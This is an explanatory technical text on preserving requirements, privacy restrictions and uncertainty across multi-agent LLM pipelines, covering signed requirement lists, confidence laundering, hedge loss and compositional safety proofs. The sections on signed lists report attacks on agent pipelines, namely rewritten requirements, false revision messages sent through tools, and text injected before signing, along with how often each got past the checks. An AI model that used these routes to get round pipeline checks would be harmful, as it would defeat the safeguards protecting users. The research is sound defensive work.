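The wording of the restriction made a large difference. In a related test, GPT-5-mini leaked the fact 35 times in 48 when told to "use discretion", 6 times when told "please consider not disclosing", and twice when told plainly that the fact was confidential. A summary that softens "do not disclose" into "use discretion" therefore loses most of the protection, even though it still mentions privacy.

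In the last test, each fact came with a field listing the audiences that could receive it. A private fact had an empty list:

```
fact: "Alex is unavailable on Tuesday at 3"      allowed_audiences: [coordinator]
fact: "Alex is seeing an immigration lawyer"     allowed_audiences: []
```

The model was supposed to mention each fact only to recipients on that fact's list. With correct lists, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek leaked in 0 of 48 outputs and Qwen3-32B in 4. When the researchers reversed the meaning of the lists, GPT-5-mini leaked in 44 of 48, about as often as with no restriction. Misspelling the field's name caused 23 leaks. The two main models leaked in 2 or 3 of 48 outputs when 5% of the audience entries were wrong, and in 11 to 15 when 30% were wrong.

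The count of zero may be too low, because the detector looked for particular phrases and known variants and could have missed a paraphrase. In another test, software deleted the forbidden phrases from each handoff, but some outputs still gave the secret away. One avoided the words "lost their job" but told the reader not to share the person's "employment status". A clearly worded sentence also protected the private fact about as well as the list did, with 0 leaks in 48 for GPT-5-mini and 1 each for the other two models.

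The advantage of a list is that ordinary code can read it, so a program could remove the second fact before the next model saw it. In this test, the downstream model still received both facts and had to follow the list on its own.

The researchers wrote the correct lists by hand from their own annotations. When models filled in a schema meant to protect privacy, GPT-5-mini leaked in 11 of 48 outputs and DeepSeek in 6.

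### Signing a list of requirements

In *Signed but Not Safe*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had models extract the requirements themselves and added an attacker who could change a requirement on purpose.

The pipeline in this study has an orchestrator, two workers and a merger. Only the orchestrator reads the user's request. It briefs the workers, each of which proposes values for some settings, and the merger combines the proposals into a decision. A request about IT access, for example, might contain three settings, two mandatory requirements, some preferences and a withdrawn draft that looks like a requirement. Satisfying the requirement under attack always took settings from both workers.

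In the signed version, the orchestrator writes down each requirement twice, once as an exact quote and once as a condition that a program can check:

```
quote:     "If 'security_review' is 1, then 'vendor_vpn' must be 0."
condition: security_review = 1  implies  vendor_vpn = 0
```

Ordinary code then takes over:

1. It removes any item whose quote doesn't appear word for word in the request, and any item whose condition it can't parse.
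2. It signs the list with a secret key that no model ever sees. Changing a single character of the list makes the signature invalid.
3. It verifies the signature when the list arrives, and stops the run if verification fails.
4. It tests the merger's decision against every condition. If the decision fails, the merger gets one chance to correct it, and after a second failure the system takes no action.

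The main experiment used Qwen3-8B on 48 tasks. In one attack, a relay between the agents rewrote a requirement. In another, a tool told one worker that the user had revised a requirement. In the third, a note told the merger that a requirement was only advisory. The table shows how often the system went ahead with a decision that broke a real requirement:

| Attack | JSON handoff, no check | Unsigned list, checked by code | Signed list, checked by code |
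|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement rewritten on the way | 91.7% | 79.2% | 0% |
| False revision sent to a worker | 64.6% | 14.6% | 14.6% |
| False note sent to the merger | 52.1% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| All three | 69.4% | 35.4% | 9.0% |

The middle column separates the effect of the check from that of the signature. The check provides all of the protection against the two false messages, because the list is intact and the program can detect that the decision violates it. It provides little protection against a rewritten requirement, because the program tests the decision against the forged condition. Only the signature is effective in that case, and the way signatures work guarantees the zero.

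With no attacker, the signed version reached a correct decision in 43.8% of runs, the same rate as the JSON version. Its unsafe decisions fell from 56.2% to 14.6%, largely because it declined to act in 39.6% of runs. Under the rewriting attack, it never completed a task.

### Checking by code and checking by a model

In the same signed runs, a language model also judged each first decision, with the same information as the program but no power to stop anything. Of the 61 decisions that broke a requirement under the two false-message attacks, the program caught 48 (78.7%) and the model 36 (59.0%). On 28 correct decisions from runs without an attack, the program's false-alarm rate was 42.9 percentage points lower than the model's.

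A program can evaluate "if this is 1, that must be 0" without error. The program missed 13 violations because the list it checked against was wrong or incomplete. A stronger model or a better prompt might narrow the gap. The other two models in the study produced too few violations for a useful comparison.

Letting the model checker stop a decision didn't protect against rewritten requirements. With a JSON handoff and a checker that had this power, the share of runs under that attack that still ended in an unsafe decision was 52.1% for Qwen3-8B, 83.3% for gpt-oss-20b and 94.4% for gemma-4-12b. The checker read the same altered handoff as the rest of the pipeline, so it had nothing to check the handoff against.

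Code can check a requirement only if someone can write it as a condition on known values. "Don't mention the contractor's health" can't be written that way, so a model or a person still has to judge whether it was followed.

### The cost with better models

Qwen3-8B broke requirements so often by itself that almost any check would have helped. The other two models were much more reliable to begin with, and for them the signed list made things worse when nobody was attacking:

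| Model, no attacker | Correct: JSON | Correct: signed | Unsafe: JSON | Unsafe: signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 43.8% | 43.8% | 56.2% | 14.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 97.2% | 63.9% | 2.8% | 11.1% |
| gemma-4-12b | 91.7% | 77.8% | 8.3% | 16.7% |

With gpt-oss-20b, the orchestrator failed to produce a usable list in 8 of 36 tasks. In five of these the code rejected every item, and in three it couldn't parse the output because of an unexpected formatting marker. Better parsing might recover those three. The unsafe decisions are more worrying, because they came from requirements that the model translated incorrectly and the program then enforced. Chen, Zhu and colleagues didn't test whether the increases in unsafe decisions were statistically significant, and each increase was only three tasks out of 36.

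For these two models, the signed list helped only when requirements had been rewritten. In those cases, the JSON handoff led to unsafe decisions in 83.3% and 100% of runs, and the signed list led to none. A team whose agents all run inside one trusted program, where nothing can alter a message on the way, might reasonably decide that the signature isn't worth the lost work. Both models are small, and the study tested no flagship model.

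### Errors that enter before the signature

In one version of the experiment, the researchers supplied a perfect list of requirements. With it, Qwen3-8B made no unsafe decisions under any attack. This follows from the design, since the program then tested the real requirements and refused anything that broke them. The remaining unsafe decisions in the signed version therefore came from errors in turning the request into a list. The perfect list also raised correct decisions without an attacker from 43.8% to 60.4%.

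Checking that each quote appears in the request didn't catch most of these errors. In 54 of the 139 items that passed, the model had quoted the request correctly but recorded a preference as mandatory. Other items paired a correct quote with an incorrect condition.

An attacker can exploit the same weakness by adding text to the request before the orchestrator reads it. The code then signs a false list, and the signature protects that false version. Chen, Zhu and colleagues tested this by adding one line to each request. Unsafe decisions with the signed list rose from 14.6% to 37.5% for Qwen3-8B, from 11.1% to 63.9% for gpt-oss-20b and from 16.7% to 97.2% for gemma-4-12b. All of these unsafe decisions involved a list that was corrupt before signing.

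They then wrote a set of checks to run just before the signature. For example, an item can be mandatory only if its quote contains a word such as "must" or "never", and every sentence in the request that states an obligation needs a matching item. If any check fails, the code doesn't sign. They applied these checks to the recorded runs:

| Model | Unsafe decisions after corruption, without the checks | With the checks | Ordinary requests refused | Refused requests that would have ended correctly |
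|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18 of 48 | 0 | 22 of 48 | 4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 23 of 36 | 0 | 4 of 36 | 1 |
| gemma-4-12b | 35 of 36 | 0 | 8 of 36 | 0 |

All 76 blocked decisions failed the test for missing requirements. Most refusals of ordinary requests discarded no usable work, even for Qwen3-8B, which refused 45.8% of them. Of its 22 refused requests, 7 would have ended in an unsafe decision and 11 had already ended without a decision. Only the last column counts finished work that the checks discarded.

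The zeros are a best case. The researchers knew the results of the attack when they wrote the checks, and they took some of the word lists from the attack's wording. The attack also didn't adapt to the checks, so the result is little evidence of how well they would work against an attacker who understands them.

### Where language turns into fields

Unsafe behaviour fell to zero or nearly zero when Sun and colleagues restored the four fields, when Wang, Goyal and colleagues attached correct audience lists, and when Chen, Zhu and colleagues supplied a perfect list of requirements. All three teams took this content from an answer key. Typed fields worked very well with that content but poorly with wrong content, so the hard part is extracting the requirement from ordinary language.

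Imperfect extraction can still be useful. In the study of shortened conversations, ordinary summaries kept only 17% of users' standing instructions on average. Wang, Zhang and colleagues then added a separate extractor that collected these instructions and attached them to the finished summary. With the extractor, over 90% of the instructions survived, and models followed them on 93.4% to 96.3% of test questions.

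Sometimes a system can avoid the extraction step. In the policy assistant, code can copy each passage's audience field into every handoff, so no model has to restate it. Another option is to compare each pending action with the user's original request instead of with a restriction passed from agent to agent. When Xu and colleagues did this, unauthorised actions fell with every model configuration, and the share of completed tasks fell by 1.6 percentage points.

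An instruction that a user types, such as "show me the answer before you send it", isn't in a field that can be copied, so a model has to recognise it as a requirement. The most direct way to catch a mistake is to show the user the extracted list before it is signed. Chen, Zhu and colleagues recommend this for irreversible actions but haven't tested it. It would depend on users reading the list carefully enough to notice what is missing.

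## How can uncertainty stay marked from one component to the next?

Uncertainty stays marked when it is recorded in its own field, ordinary code copies that field at every handoff, and only one component can clear it. Uncertainty expressed only in a model's wording often disappears when the next model rewrites the text. A separate field preserves a mark whether or not the mark is correct.

### What an interface leaves out

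A component often weighs several possible outputs and passes on only one. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, give the example of an agent choosing between three search queries. In one case the agent gives them probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02. In another it gives them 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. It sends the first query both times, so the search tool receives the same text. If $\pi$ is the distribution over queries and $\Phi$ is the interface that selects one, then

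$$\pi_1 \neq \pi_2 \qquad \text{but} \qquad \Phi(\pi_1) = \Phi(\pi_2) = q_1$$

Any score that a later component calculates from $q_1$ alone must be the same in both cases, so it can't distinguish a firm choice from a near-tie. The later component may still detect that the search results are poor, but it can't recover how close the other two queries came to being chosen.

Shi and colleagues call the result confidence laundering. An uncertain decision reaches the next component as a well-formed query or a fluent answer, and that component relies on it too much. In one of their examples, a user asks where the composer of the soundtrack for *The Dark Knight* was born. The search results list two composers, Hans Zimmer and James Newton Howard, but the agent passes on only that Zimmer composed it and was born in Germany. The next component then has no reason to ask which composer the user meant.

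### One signal across two handoffs

Passing on a number isn't enough if the next component misunderstands what the number is about. Xia and colleagues therefore describe an uncertainty signal by five parts: the signal itself, what it is about, what it is for, where it is available, and a pair recording whose doubt it expresses and who acts on it. They follow one signal through the policy assistant after the search has found little about contractors:

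| Part | Inside the Writer | After the first handoff | After the second handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | The model's internal confidence | A confidence value that software can read | A warning that the policy on contractors looks incomplete |
| About | The draft | The draft | Whether there is enough information to decide |
| For | Controlling the next step | Controlling the next step | Informing a person |
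| Available | Inside one model call | In the system's stored data | On the reader's screen |
| Whose doubt, and who acts | Model, model | Model, system | System, human |

Xia and colleagues count two changes at the first handoff and three at the second, but their notation shows three at the first and changes to all five parts at the second. Doubt about a draft has become doubt about whether the staff member can decide at all. That change is right here, but software can also make such a change by accident.

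The Retriever might give a passage a score of 0.9 for how well it matches the question, and a later component might treat this as a 90% chance that the answer is right. Xia and colleagues call this change in what a signal is taken to mean object drift. They call another error role mismatch, where a signal suited to one use is put to a different one. For example, a score may rank drafts well enough to sort them for a reviewer but be a poor cut-off for sending answers automatically, because a cut-off depends on the value itself being right.

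They propose putting uncertainty into the contract between components, including what the uncertainty signal is about and what it may be used for. They don't give rules for doing this, and they list as an open problem the conditions under which a signal stays accurate and keeps its meaning after a handoff.

### Is one number enough?

Suppose the Writer attaches a confidence of 0.6 to its answer about the contractor's laptop. The question may be ambiguous, in which case the assistant should ask the staff member what they meant, or the passages may contain too little information, in which case it should search again. Shi and colleagues' main objection to a single score is that it doesn't distinguish between these cases.

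They tested four kinds of handoff with Qwen-1.5B, a small model that answered questions by searching the web. The questions came from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions need facts from several sources. The model answered each question 20 times, and the researchers grouped the answers by meaning. If the answers spread across many groups, they labelled the question uncertain. A predictor then had to recover that label from whatever the handoff contained:

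| Contents of the handoff | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.618 | 70.3% |
| Answer and a score | 0.667 | 76.7% |
| Answer and a description of the doubt in words | 0.785 | 79.2% |
| Answer and a vector from the model's internal state | 0.874 | 89.3% |

AUROC is the chance that the predictor ranks a random uncertain question above a random certain one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The accuracy column is less impressive than it looks, because about 79% of the questions counted as uncertain under a strict cut-off. If the predictor was scored with the same cut-off, it could have matched the third row by always answering "uncertain".

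The labels also measure only whether answers vary, so a model that gives the same wrong answer 20 times counts as certain. The predictor only had to detect the uncertainty, not act on it. A separate comparison of several models is closer to what a pipeline needs. For every model compared, the downstream component was less overconfident when it received an uncertainty signal.

The description in words did much better than the score, which supports the objection to using a single number. Shi and colleagues still accept scores and short explanations where the risk is simple. None of their four handoffs had a typed field that named the kind of doubt, so the experiment doesn't show whether a vector would work better than such a field.

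### LProp: passing the alternatives along

A vector helps only if the next component can use it. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LProp*, build a handoff that the receiver can revise. It lists the candidate answers, and each has a weight and a vector. The weights add up to 1. When new evidence arrives, a small trained network reads the vectors and the evidence and gives each candidate a number $\rho_i$, which is higher the more the evidence favours it. In one version of the method, the new weights are

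$$w_i^{\text{new}} = \frac{w_i^{\text{old}}\, e^{\rho_i}}{\sum_j w_j^{\text{old}}\, e^{\rho_j}}$$

Suppose the policy assistant passes on "yes, approve it" with weight 0.55 and "no" with 0.45. A later search finds a passage that excludes contractors, and the network gives "no" a $\rho$ of 1 and "yes" a $\rho$ of 0. This multiplies the weight of "no" by about 2.72 before the division, giving new weights of 0.69 for "no" and 0.31 for "yes". The answer switches to "no", with a remaining uncertainty of 0.31. If the assistant had passed on only the answer "yes", the receiver would have had no weights to update.

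The researchers compared LProp with four earlier methods on four benchmarks, using two models. The first component saw private evidence, and the second saw only the handoff and some public evidence. F1 measures how much an answer's words overlap with those of the correct answer. AUROC here measures how well a method ranks wrong answers as riskier than right ones.

| Benchmark and model | F1: LProp | F1: best other | AUROC: LProp | AUROC: best other |
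|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, Qwen3-8B | 83.1% | 78.7% | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| StrategyQA, Qwen3-8B | 72.5% | 67.5% | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| MMLU maths, Qwen3-8B | 89.5% | 89.2% | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-8B | 52.5% | 51.3% | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| BoolQ, Mistral-7B | 80.1% | 71.9% | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| StrategyQA, Mistral-7B | 65.0% | 59.2% | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| MMLU maths, Mistral-7B | 58.9% | 46.8% | 0.72 | 0.45 |
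| HotpotQA, Mistral-7B | 40.2% | 29.0% | 0.85 | 0.60 |

LProp leads in every row, though on two of the Qwen benchmarks the answers themselves barely improved. It also used the fewest tokens in all eight settings. On average it used 61.2% fewer than AUQ, which stores confidence and explanations as text and asks the model to reflect on them, and 71.1% fewer than UProp, which samples extra runs. Using fewer tokens doesn't necessarily mean using less time or memory, because LProp also has to extract, store and update vectors. Its network learns from labelled examples of each task, which may explain part of its lead over methods that rely on prompting or sampling.

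A further test with Qwen3-8B is better evidence for the vectors. It compared the full handoff with probabilities alone and with a 128-token summary in words. The full handoff produced more correct answers on all four benchmarks, so a richer handoff can improve what the next component does as well as what it can detect.

The method needs access to a model's internal states, which services that return only text don't provide. A vector from one model also can't be passed to a different one. A type can express this restriction just as it names an encoder, for instance as Doubt(n, m) for a vector of length n made by model m. But a type checker can't determine from the vector whether the Sender must show a warning, so the handoff also needs something readable, such as LProp's candidate weights or a plain mark.

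### What happens to hedges in rewritten text

Many pipelines express uncertainty only in prose, without a vector or a mark. In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) tested how well uncertainty expressed this way is preserved. They used a rule-based program to extract 9,184 pairs of a cue and a target from 1,200 clinical documents, 200 from each of six types. In "possible pneumonia", the cue is "possible" and the target is "pneumonia". Each cue belongs to one of five levels: certainly absent, probable, possible, undetermined, or something to check. They didn't use a language model for the extraction because it might have made the same errors as the models being tested. Two reviewers checked 891 pairs and found 82% correct.

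Three models did two tasks, a handoff summary for another clinician and a plain-language version for the patient. They worked once with a basic prompt and once with an added instruction to stick to the source and not turn hedged statements into definite ones. Of the targets that survived in the output, these are the shares that kept their level and the shares that became definite statements:

| Model and task | Level kept: basic | Level kept: instructed | Made definite: basic | Made definite: instructed |
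|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, summary | 43.3% | 62.5% | 41.9% | 24.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, summary | 45.6% | 62.5% | 38.1% | 23.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b, summary | 44.4% | 56.2% | 37.9% | 29.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, patient version | 33.6% | 43.4% | 45.0% | 40.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, patient version | 39.0% | 46.1% | 42.7% | 37.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, patient version | 37.8% | 47.7% | 42.8% | 34.4% |

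With the basic prompt, the models kept the original level less than half the time. They rarely made a statement more doubtful than it was in the source (about 1% to 2% of surviving targets). The instruction helped in every case, and more with summaries than with patient versions, but even at best, more than a third of the levels changed or disappeared.

With the basic prompt, only 33% to 55% of targets reached the output at all, though leaving things out is part of summarising. All the outputs scored about 82% on BERTScore, a standard measure of textual similarity, so the scores didn't reveal the problem.

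Over a third of the pairs are firm denials such as "no pneumonia", so these rates don't measure doubt alone. The published categories also don't account for 7% to 16% of surviving targets. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Models lose hedges only partly because they fail to understand them. When Du and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash directly for the level of 500 cues, it was right 78.4% of the time. It did best on denials and worst on "possible", which it often confused with neighbouring levels. But when it rewrote documents with the basic prompt, it kept the level in only 39% to 46% of surviving targets. Since the model was better at classifying levels than at preserving them, a pipeline can have a model classify each statement once and use ordinary code to carry the result.

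### A type for uncertain values

Programming languages had a way to keep uncertainty marked before language models were common. *Uncertain&lt;T&gt;* (Bornholt, Mytkowicz and McKinley, 2013) addresses programs that treat estimates as facts. A phone's position reading may be several metres off, so an app that treats the reading as exact can show someone walking through a wall. An app that calculates speed from two such readings compounds the errors and may report a pedestrian moving at 59 miles per hour.

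Uncertain&lt;T&gt; replaces a single value of type T with a distribution over possible values. For example, an Uncertain&lt;Number&gt; representing speed describes how likely each speed is. Arithmetic on these distributions produces new distributions, so the uncertainty carries over to the result. The post *Uncertain⟨T⟩* explains that, in Swift, comparing two uncertain values gives the probability that the comparison is true instead of a plain yes or no.

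The program still has to act at some point, so the developer must decide how much evidence is enough. An example in the docs.rs documentation for a Rust version estimates a car's speed as 55 with a standard deviation of 5. It issues a ticket only if the chance that the speed is above 60 exceeds 95%. Here the chance is about 16%, so the driver gets no ticket. In the published version of the original paper, Bornholt and colleagues describe a runtime that evaluates such conditions by drawing samples and applying a statistical test, only when the program needs the result.

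Their method requires an expert to supply the error distribution. This is feasible for a position sensor because engineers can measure its errors, but nobody has an equivalent error model for the Writer's claims about contractor laptops. The policy assistant can still follow the principle that doubt stays in the type until a deliberate step removes it, but it needs a cruder way to represent doubt than a distribution.

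### Marking rules for the policy assistant

The crudest useful version has two marks, confirmed and unconfirmed, with unconfirmed as the weaker. A Claim contains a text, the passages it cites and a mark. Components can create or change claims only through four operations:

```
write   : Text → Claim              the mark is always "unconfirmed"
join    : Claim × Claim → Claim     the mark is the weaker of the two
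confirm : Claim × Passage → Claim   the mark becomes "confirmed"
show    : Claim → Screen            prints the text and the mark together
```

Only the Checker can call `confirm`. Most programming languages can enforce this by making `confirm` private to the Checker's code. `confirm` also checks that the assistant retrieved the passage for this question, and it records the passage's identifier in the claim.

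Components may pass a claim on unchanged. If a component changes the wording, it has to call `write`, which returns a new, unconfirmed claim. Without this rule, a model could soften or strengthen a confirmed sentence and leave it still marked as confirmed.

Under these rules, the Sender cannot access a claim's text. It can only call `show`, so it can no longer print a claim without its status.

`join` may only put claims side by side. If "employees can claim a laptop" and "contractors can claim travel" are both confirmed, a sentence that states both can be marked confirmed too. "Contractors can claim a laptop" doesn't follow from them, so a component that outputs it has added a new claim, which needs its own check.

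### The proof

The rules guarantee that if a claim appears on the screen without the mark "unconfirmed", the Checker has confirmed the claim, or each of the claims it consists of, against a cited passage.

The proof goes through every way in which a claim can get the mark "confirmed":

1. `write` never gives it.
2. `join` gives it only if both parts already have it.
3. `confirm` gives it, but only the Checker can call `confirm`, and only with a passage.
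4. Passing a claim on leaves its mark as it was.

Every claim results from finitely many such steps, so tracing a confirmed claim back through them always leads to at least one call to `confirm`. Any other claim reaches the Sender still marked "unconfirmed", and `show` prints that mark.

The proof holds for any number of components, including loops and branches, because it doesn't depend on their order. It holds even if the Writer misbehaves, provided that the code for the four operations is correct, no other component can call `confirm`, and text reaches the reader only through `show`.

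Like a single score, two marks can't show why a claim is in doubt. To record the reason, each claim can instead carry a list of open doubts, such as "no passage found", "passages conflict" or "question unclear". `join` merges the two lists, only the Checker can remove an entry, and a claim counts as confirmed when its list is empty. The proof barely changes, and the assistant can use the list to decide whether to search again or ask the staff member a question.

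### How a free-text field defeats the proof

Suppose a designer wants friendlier answers and adds an opening paragraph, which the Writer composes:

```
CheckedDraft = { opening : Text, claims : List(Claim) }
```

The Writer opens with "Good news, you can approve the laptop". The Sender prints that sentence and, further down, the same statement marked "unconfirmed". Every Claim was handled according to the rules, and the pipeline passes its type check, but the reader has already seen the unsupported statement without a mark. The proof fails because text now reaches the screen without going through `show`.

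Judging by the clinical results, instructing the Writer to keep its hedges in the opening would be a weak fix. A safer option is to build the opening from a template that contains no claims about policy. The designer could also treat the whole paragraph as one claim and give it the weakest mark found on anything the Writer read. That will often put a warning on harmless text, but it never leaves a doubtful statement unmarked.

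The types also don't restrict the text inside a Claim. The Writer could produce the single claim "Contractors can have a phone, and a laptop as well" with a passage that mentions only phones. If the Checker confirms the claim because the passage supports the part about phones, the part about laptops gets the mark too. A type checker can't count the assertions in a sentence, so a model or a person has to split them up, and the proof doesn't cover how well they do it.

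### Keeping a mark and setting it correctly

A Checker that calls `confirm` on every claim, with any retrieved passage, satisfies all the rules. The marks would arrive intact but give no information about which claims are supported. Their value depends on whether the Checker's judgments are right.

Confirming the claims to which the Writer assigns high confidence works only if its stated confidence is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the statements it gives 80% confidence are true. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, using records of agents built on four models, with runs of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the current step number. Averages over whole runs also hid overconfidence that appeared only in the later steps.

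Good calibration at each step wouldn't settle the matter for a whole run either. If two steps are each right 90% of the time, both are right in 80% to 90% of runs, depending on whether their errors coincide. (How such failure rates add up is the subject of a later section.)

The LProp experiments suggest a similar problem with weaker models. With Mistral-7B, the risk scores from AUQ, the method that keeps confidence as text, had an AUROC below 0.5 on three of the four benchmarks, meaning that wrong answers there tended to get lower risk scores than right ones.

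Hedging words are no more dependable than numbers. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested whether a model uses words such as "probably" consistently by its own standards. They estimated a model's internal confidence in a sentence by sampling more answers and counting how many contradicted it. They then averaged this confidence for each hedging word, testing 13 models on 11 datasets.

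Within one dataset, this average predicted the confidence behind new uses of the same hedge with a mean error of 0.08 to 0.16, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the average from one dataset was applied to another, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. For GPT-5, it rose from 0.11 to 0.26. The averages for different hedges were also close together, so the choice of hedge carried little information.

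Most models ranked their hedges in a similar order across datasets, but much of that agreement came from sentences with no hedge. Without those sentences, the rank correlation for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27. These figures compare a model's words with its own consistency, not with whether its statements are true, so a consistent hedge could still be wrong. A fixed table that converts "probably" into 0.7 would be unreliable even as a record of the model's own confidence.

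It is therefore better to have the Checker compare each claim with its passage, and to measure its errors on real questions. Suppose it confirms 95% of supported claims and mistakenly confirms 25% of unsupported ones. On routine questions, where 80 of every 100 claims have support, it confirms 76 of those and 5 others, so about 6% of confirmed claims are wrong. On questions about contractors, where the policies say little, perhaps only 40 of 100 claims have support. The same Checker then confirms 38 of those and 15 others, so about 28% of confirmed claims are wrong. The rules carry the mark equally well in both cases, so a team has to measure how reliable the mark is for each kind of question separately.

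## Which safety constraints still hold when safe components are joined?

A safety constraint still holds if every component preserves it, whatever earlier components have done. It also holds if each component guarantees what the next one assumes. It can fail if the harm comes from a combination of outputs and the designer has tested each component only by itself.

### Contracts that fit end to end

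A behaviour is the complete record of one run, including what a component received and what it did. A contract is a pair of sets of behaviours, the assumption A and the guarantee G. A component M meets the contract if each of its behaviours either satisfies the guarantee or falls outside the assumption:

$$M \subseteq G \cup \overline{A}$$

Here $\overline{A}$ contains every behaviour that violates the assumption. For example, the policy assistant's Writer has to cite its passages only if it receives at most five and all of them come from policies in force. If it receives six and cites none, it still meets its contract.

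*Composing Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1993) stresses that an assumption doesn't constrain the environment. A system can assume that its user never presses two keys at once, but it can't prevent the user from doing so. Similarly, the Writer can't stop the Ranker from sending a lapsed policy, so someone has to show that the Ranker won't.

Under the chaining rule, if the Ranker meets the contract $(A_1, G_1)$, the Writer meets $(A_2, G_2)$, and $G_1$ implies $A_2$, then the pair meets $(A_1, G_2)$. To prove it, take any run of the pair in which $A_1$ holds. The Ranker meets its contract, so $G_1$ holds. $G_1$ implies $A_2$, so the Writer's contract gives $G_2$. Hoare's rule for two consecutive steps is a special case, with preconditions as assumptions and postconditions as guarantees.

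The Ranker's guarantee can be stronger than the Writer needs. If the Writer assumes it will receive at most five passages, a Ranker limit of three satisfies that assumption, but a limit of eight doesn't, even if the Ranker rarely sends more than five.

### Conditions that every step preserves

Some constraints must hold across the whole pipeline at every moment, such as "this month's laptop exceptions cost at most $2,000 in total". Call such a constraint $I$. If $I$ holds at the start, and every component keeps $I$ true whenever it starts with $I$ true, then $I$ holds throughout every run.

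The proof is by induction on the number of steps. $I$ holds before the first step. If it holds after $n$ steps, the next component starts with $I$ true and keeps it true, so it also holds after $n+1$ steps. As in the proof about uncertainty marks, the order of the components doesn't matter. A team that adds a component has to check only the new one.

Components that each obey a safety constraint on their own can still break it when joined. Suppose a pipeline may spend at most $2,000 in total, and each of its two purchasing tools limits only its own spending to $2,000. Together they can spend $4,000. To preserve the constraint, each tool must read the total spent so far and refuse any purchase that would push it over the limit.

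Even this can fail if the tools run at the same time. With $1,500 already spent, each could read that figure and approve $400, bringing the total to $2,300. The proof depends on reading the total and spending the money being one uninterrupted step, so the software has to enforce that, for example by locking the total.

### When two components rely on each other

The Writer and Checker form a loop, so each one's guarantee may depend on an assumption about the other's output. The chaining rule no longer applies, because neither guarantee can be established first. *Proofs of Networks of Processes* (Misra and Chandy, 1981) presents a proof method for processes that communicate only through messages. The method uses a pair of assertions for each process. Abadi and Lamport credit Misra and Chandy with a rule that handles such circular assumptions when every condition is a safety property, which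 states that something bad never happens.

*Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) gives a small example of why this restriction matters. One process repeatedly copies the variable d into c, and another copies c into d. Both variables start at 0.

| Each process guarantees | If the other variable | Result for the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Its variable is always 0 | Is always 0 | Both stay 0, as guaranteed |
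| Its variable eventually becomes 1 | Eventually becomes 1 | Both stay 0, so the guarantee fails |

One process would have to change its variable first to break "always 0", and that would violate its own contract because its assumption would still be true at that moment. There is no such moment for "eventually 1", because a process can break it by waiting forever.

The policy assistant could fail in the same way. Suppose the Writer finalises a draft once the Checker approves it, and the Checker approves a draft once the Writer finalises it. Both components meet their contracts, but the staff member never gets an answer.

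The definition of a contract also needs tightening for such loops, because it accepts a run in which a component breaks its guarantee before the environment breaks the assumption. Abadi and Lamport (1995) require the guarantee to hold at least one step longer than the assumption. Induction then works again, because if every assumption has held through step $n$, every guarantee holds through step $n+1$, and those guarantees imply the assumptions for step $n+1$.

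The assumptions have to be safety properties, but Abadi and Lamport proved in 1993 that the guarantees may also include things that must eventually happen. A designer who distrusts circular arguments can often avoid them, because *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning* (2000) gives an efficient way to turn proofs that use its circular rules into non-circular ones.

### Two harmless tools and a named salary

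Suppose the company adds two tools to the policy assistant. Payroll lists salaries by staff number, and Directory matches staff numbers to names. No user may learn a named person's salary. A tester who tries each tool alone finds no violation, but a user who calls both can match names to salaries.

This is consistent with the induction proof, because Directory doesn't preserve the condition "the user can't work out a named salary". If the user already has the Payroll list, Directory's answer lets them work one out. The tester missed this because every test started with a user who knew nothing.

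Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, turns this kind of failure into a theorem. Each capability is a point. Each rule has a set of inputs and a set of outputs, and it fires only when all its inputs are present. Once the system has a capability, it keeps it. The salary case needs three rules:

```
1. payroll access                         → salaries by number
2. directory access                       → names by number
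3. salaries by number + names by number   → named salaries
```

The closure of a starting set A is everything the system can eventually reach from it. A program computes it in rounds:

$$C_0 = A, \qquad C_{i+1} = C_i \cup \{\text{outputs of every rule whose inputs are all in } C_i\}$$

It stops when a round adds nothing new.

| Start | Added in round 1 | Added in round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll access | Salaries by number | Nothing |
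| Directory access | Names by number | Nothing |
| Both | Salaries by number, names by number | Named salaries |

A set is safe if its closure contains no forbidden point. Spera proves that two safe sets can have an unsafe union. The proof uses three points, $u_1$, $u_2$ and a forbidden $f$, with one rule that produces $f$ from $u_1$ and $u_2$ together. The sets $\{u_1\}$ and $\{u_2\}$ are each their own closure, so both are safe, but their union is unsafe because the closure of $\{u_1, u_2\}$ contains $f$.

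Joining safe sets can't produce an unsafe one if every rule has a single input. Any forbidden point could then be traced back to one starting point, and whichever set contained that starting point would already have been unsafe.

Rules with several inputs are common. Spera examined 900 tool-use traces from two public datasets and found joint dependencies in 383 of them (42.6%), with a higher share in ToolBench (47.4%) than in TaskBench (36.5%). These are ordinary dependencies, such as a flight booking that needs both a price and a visa check, so the figure doesn't measure how many traces were dangerous.

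The ToolBench figure is also less certain than it looks, because an automatic rule identified the dependencies. Two people labelled a tenth of those traces by hand and agreed well with each other (a kappa of 0.81), but that doesn't show how accurate the rule is. Spera planned to repeat the count on two other datasets but had no results when the paper appeared.

### Checking the combination

Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is old. Logicians already knew of the same effect in systems of if-then rules, and security researchers have studied dangerous combinations of privileges for decades. The paper's contribution is to apply the idea to AI agents.

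Its claim that better component design can't fix the failure is too strong. If Payroll labelled each salary with a fresh random number instead of the staff number, the user could no longer join the lists that way. A program that computes the closure of both tools together would also find the problem in two rounds. The theorem only shows that checking each component alone isn't enough.

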